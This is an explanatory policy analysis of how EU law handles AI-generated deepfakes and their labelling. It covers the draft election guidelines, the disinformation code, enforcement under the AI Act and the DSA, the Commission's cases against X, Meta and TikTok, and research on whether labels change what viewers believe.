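The Commission published a draft revision of the election guidelines on 10 November 2026 and accepted comments until 23 November. It had not adopted the revision by early December, so the 2024 text remained in force.

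In its summary of the main changes, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* lists clear deepfake labels that stay in place when users share the content, under "New safeguards against AI-generated content". The 2024 guidelines already recommended such labels. The more substantial addition is that illegal deepfakes of candidates should "come down fast". The 2024 chapter on generative AI recommended reducing the reach of AI disinformation about the electoral process, but not specifically the rapid removal of illegal deepfakes of candidates.

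This is consistent with Recital 136 because the call for fast removal applies only to illegal deepfakes. The Commission stresses that the draft does not call for platforms to delete lawful content.

Other proposed changes concern how far such a video spreads before anyone labels it. The 2024 text recommends that platforms regularly assess their recommender systems and let outsiders test them for manipulation. The draft would schedule tests before every national election and add a record of changes to the recommender system in the six months before the vote. Candidates would have dedicated channels to contact platforms, which could help if the network's detectors missed the video. Within 30 days of an election, platforms would be expected to send the Commission and national authorities a report on their mitigation measures and publish a version of it.

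### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

Some platforms have also made commitments under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Signatories agreed its main text in 2022, and the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services approved its conversion into a DSA code of conduct in February 2025. According to the Transparency Centre, the signatories' website, the conversion required only technical amendments and minimal changes to the preamble. The code's commitments on AI content are therefore older than the AI Act.

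Digital Watch reported in *The EU’s new anti-disinformation code foresees sets of obligations* that the 2022 code encouraged signatories to cooperate against manipulative behaviour, including malicious deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues noted that the code also commits platforms to warn users about manipulative AI content. A label on the election video could serve as such a warning, whether the network recognised the video from its mark or in some other way.

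Participation in the disinformation code is voluntary, and signatories may withdraw. But according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Article 37 of the DSA requires a yearly independent audit of whether very large platforms comply with their commitments. The DSA also lists cooperation through codes of conduct as a possible mitigation measure, and point 26 of the election guidelines advises platforms to draw on the disinformation code.

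If the network had signed the relevant commitments but routinely left videos like the fake withdrawal without a warning, its auditor could report that the network had not kept them. The Commission could use that finding as evidence in a case under Article 35, but it would still have to show that the network's mitigation measures as a whole were inadequate. A network that had not signed would avoid the audit of these commitments but would still have to mitigate the risk.

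## Enforcement and evidence that labels reach and inform people

When a deepfake video reaches voters without a label, the fault may lie with the company that provides the AI generator, the consultancy that posted the video or the social network that spread it. Different authorities supervise these companies.

| Failure | Who is responsible | Who enforces the duty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
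| The generator adds no mark | Provider | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| The deepfake has no label | Deployer | Usually a national authority | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| The platform does too little about the risk | Very large platform | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Who can act

The AI Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU rules. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. A candidate could therefore report a consultancy that posted a fake video without a label.

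The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is normally the higher of the two amounts in the table. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower one, as the European Commission explains in its guidelines. A consultancy with a yearly turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €60,000, which a well-funded campaign might accept as a cost.

Under the guidelines, a deepfake made before 2 August 2026 does not need a label if someone publishes it after that date, but AI text of the same age does. A consultancy could apparently post a deepfake from July 2026 during a later campaign without breaching Article 50, although the Commission encourages it to add a label. The network's duties under the DSA would be the same as for a new video.

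The Commission's AI Office takes the place of national authorities for some AI systems. The AI Omnibus gave the office exclusive competence over systems that run on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. It also gave the office exclusive competence over AI systems that are part of a very large platform or qualify as one. The Commission's guidelines mention only the first of these powers.

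The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems, but it supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. If the consultancy made its video with the social network's own generator, the AI Office would examine whether the generator marked the video, and a national authority would examine whether the consultancy labelled it. The Commission's DSA staff would examine how the network handled the risk.

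A national authority that suspects a breach within the AI Office's remit can ask the office to step in. The office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is too slow for a video that appears two days before a vote. Once it investigates, it can inspect premises, demand access to the AI system, make a company's commitments binding, and impose periodic penalties on a company that does not cooperate.

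The Omnibus limits evidence sharing between AI Office and DSA investigators. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, and according to Recital 32 of the Omnibus, information obtained under one law may be used under the other only if the company agrees. If DSA staff found documents showing that a network's generator left out marks, the AI Office might have to obtain them again using its own powers. The authorities must also take account of earlier fines for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

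As a percentage of turnover, the DSA's maximum fine for a very large platform is twice the AI Act's maximum for a missing mark, but a breach of the broader DSA duty is harder to prove.

### The investigation of X over Grok

The most prominent DSA case on AI-generated content concerns Grok, the AI system built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask it to undress people in photographs, including children. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Grok generated and X spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

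The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. The Commission suspects that X did not properly assess and mitigate the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. It is also examining whether X should have sent it a separate risk report before launching the functions.

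At the same time, the Commission extended an investigation it had opened in December 2023 to cover X's planned switch to a recommender system based on Grok. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, the suspected failures would infringe Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the DSA. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no decision on Grok, and Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open.

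The DSA applies more easily to X than to Grok because, as Verfassungsblog explained, the law regulates services that carry their users' content, whereas Grok generates its own. X's risk assessment must still cover the systems that are part of its service.

X might still dispute that Grok is one of those systems. Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between the two that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system. In either case, X should have assessed it, but did not do so in any of its three annual risk reports. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a "low risk item". Any system that starts from a company's own assessment has this weakness. It matters for deepfakes in general because a platform that leaves its generator out of the report will not plan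 measures for it either.

The case will provide little evidence about marking or labelling. The Commission's announcement does not mention either, and labels would not have made these images lawful. Most of the conduct also came before Article 50 applied and before the Omnibus gave the AI Office power over AI systems built into platforms. The investigation tests whether the Commission can enforce the duty to assess a new AI function before launch. That duty would also apply to a generator that users could use against an election candidate.

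The DSA has since begun to apply to AI services that are not part of a social network. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) describes it as the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct DSA supervision. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. It will then have to assess the service's systemic risks. It is less certain how far a designation as a search engine covers images that ChatGPT creates from scratch.

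### Other cases under the DSA

As of early December 2026, no DSA decision had depended on whether a platform labelled AI-generated content, in an election or elsewhere. In March 2024 the Commission sent eight very large platforms and search engines requests for information on generative AI, including deepfakes and the manipulation of voters. Such requests gather evidence but do not establish a breach. When the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over the Romanian presidential election, it focused on recommender systems and political advertising.

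In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks, poor advertising transparency and insufficient data access for researchers. This is the nearest thing to a decision on labels. Users could take a checkmark as a sign that X had verified an account, and the Commission considered that this could expose them to scams and manipulation. A platform can therefore breach the DSA by using a misleading label, though the reasoning does not show that it must add an accurate one.

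X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department had applied to support the company. A spokesperson replied that the Commission was enforcing the law objectively and had a solid case.

A more recent case concerns deepfakes in scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated or manipulated content to make it look as though public figures had profited from an investment. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had not sufficiently assessed this tactic and had taken weak measures against scam advertisements, although the risk had remained largely unchanged across its first four annual reports.

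The Commission suggested that Meta verify advertisers, make it easier to report scams, train its reviewers and exchange warnings with banks. It did not suggest AI labels. This makes sense for fraud, because the platform should stop the advertisement, and an "AI-generated" label might leave the investment offer looking genuine. The findings are provisional, and Meta can still contest them.

The Meta case also shows how long enforcement takes. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. Its first fine against X followed a two-year investigation. In November 2026, it also issued preliminary findings against TikTok over the "rabbit hole" effect of its recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Decisions that take this long can change how a platform prepares for the next election,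 but they come too late to correct what voters have already seen.

### How often marks and labels appear

Most of the available evidence on marking and labelling predates August 2026, when Article 50 began to apply, so it provides a baseline for companies' practices but cannot show the effect of the new duties.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice*, examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and adequate deepfake labelling in 18%. Because these figures count generators rather than images, the share of marked images online could be much higher than 38% if the few most popular generators mark their output, though people who want unmarked images could still use a generator that does not mark them.

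Platforms also have to turn a mark into a label. *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (Indicator, 2025) reports that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube together labelled about 30% of 516 test posts containing AI-generated images and videos. For a smaller test, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real*, The Washington Post (2025) used a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried signed metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and viewers had to open its description to see this.

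Article 35 of the DSA does not require a label on every AI image, so neither test establishes that a platform broke the law. The platform may have lost the mark, failed to look for it or decided not to act on it, and a missing label does not show which of these happened. But the Washington Post's result is hard to attribute to the generator, because the mark was present at upload.

YouTube's notice also illustrates the problem of information that people can easily miss. The Commission considers that such information, for example a notice under layers of menus, does not meet the AI Act's standard of being clear and distinguishable. That standard applies to deployers, so a platform that voluntarily adds its own label under the DSA does not have to meet it. However, a notice that few people open would be weak evidence that the mitigation measure is effective.

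### What a label changes for viewers

A viewer can accept that a video is artificial and still believe what it seems to show. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

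This resembles the case of a candidate who appears to admit taking a bribe, and it supports the advice in the Commission's election guidelines to combine labels with fact-checks.

Labels on written arguments seem to have even less influence. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on their attitudes, on how accurate they found the message or on whether they intended to share it.

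That result does not necessarily count against labels. A sound argument for a policy is still sound if a machine wrote it, so readers may have been right to judge it on its content. The same reasoning does not apply to a fabricated recording, because a recording's value as evidence depends on whether the event it shows took place.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline as false, and it occurred even when the headline was true. An honest publisher that discloses its use of AI may therefore lose some credibility.

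All three studies ensured that participants received the information about AI. People scrolling through a feed may not notice a small icon, so the effects on a real platform could be weaker. The Commission's draft election guidelines and the labelling code cover the design and persistence of labels, but a platform would have to run its own tests to learn how many users notice them.

If people come to expect labels on AI content, they may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. At the rate Indicator found, about seven in ten AI-generated posts would have no label and could be mistaken for real ones. The strength of this effect for deepfakes probably depends on how reliable users think the platform's labelling is, so a platform that advertises its labels should also be open about the AI content it fails to label.

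### Objections and replies

Critics of labelling often point out that it depends on the cooperation of people who do not want to deceive. A forger can pick a generator that adds no mark, remove the mark or leave out the label. The Commission can answer that the AI Act requires the provider to mark output, so this step does not depend on the forger. Its guidelines also let authorities treat output as non-compliant even where a provider outside the EU did not foresee its use in the EU. But an authority first has to find the output, and it may be unable to enforce the rules against the tool's maker.

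The more convincing reply is that the DSA does not depend on marks. The Commission's proposals to Meta concern the people behind the advertisements and how the platform detects them, and those measures would work against deepfakes made with any tool. The EU has gone further and banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts whether adding such rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones.

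Platforms have labelled too much content as well as too little. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta was labelling real photographs "Made with AI" after minor retouching. Meta acknowledged that its labels did not always match people's expectations, changed the wording to "AI info" and later moved the notice for content that had only been edited into a menu. This reduced misleading labels on genuine photographs but made some correct labels harder to find. The AI Act's distinction between standard edits and substantive changes should help, provided the mark records which kind was made.

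The evidence best supports the objection that platforms have only weak duties to carry marks through to users. The general duty in Article 35 carries a high maximum fine and lets a very large platform choose a better measure than a label where one exists. It is weak because the platform writes the first assessment of its own risks, as X did without mentioning Grok, and the Commission may need years to prove that assessment wrong. A regulator could shorten that process by asking platforms for figures they can readily produce, such as how many uploads arrive with a readable mark and how many of those get a label.
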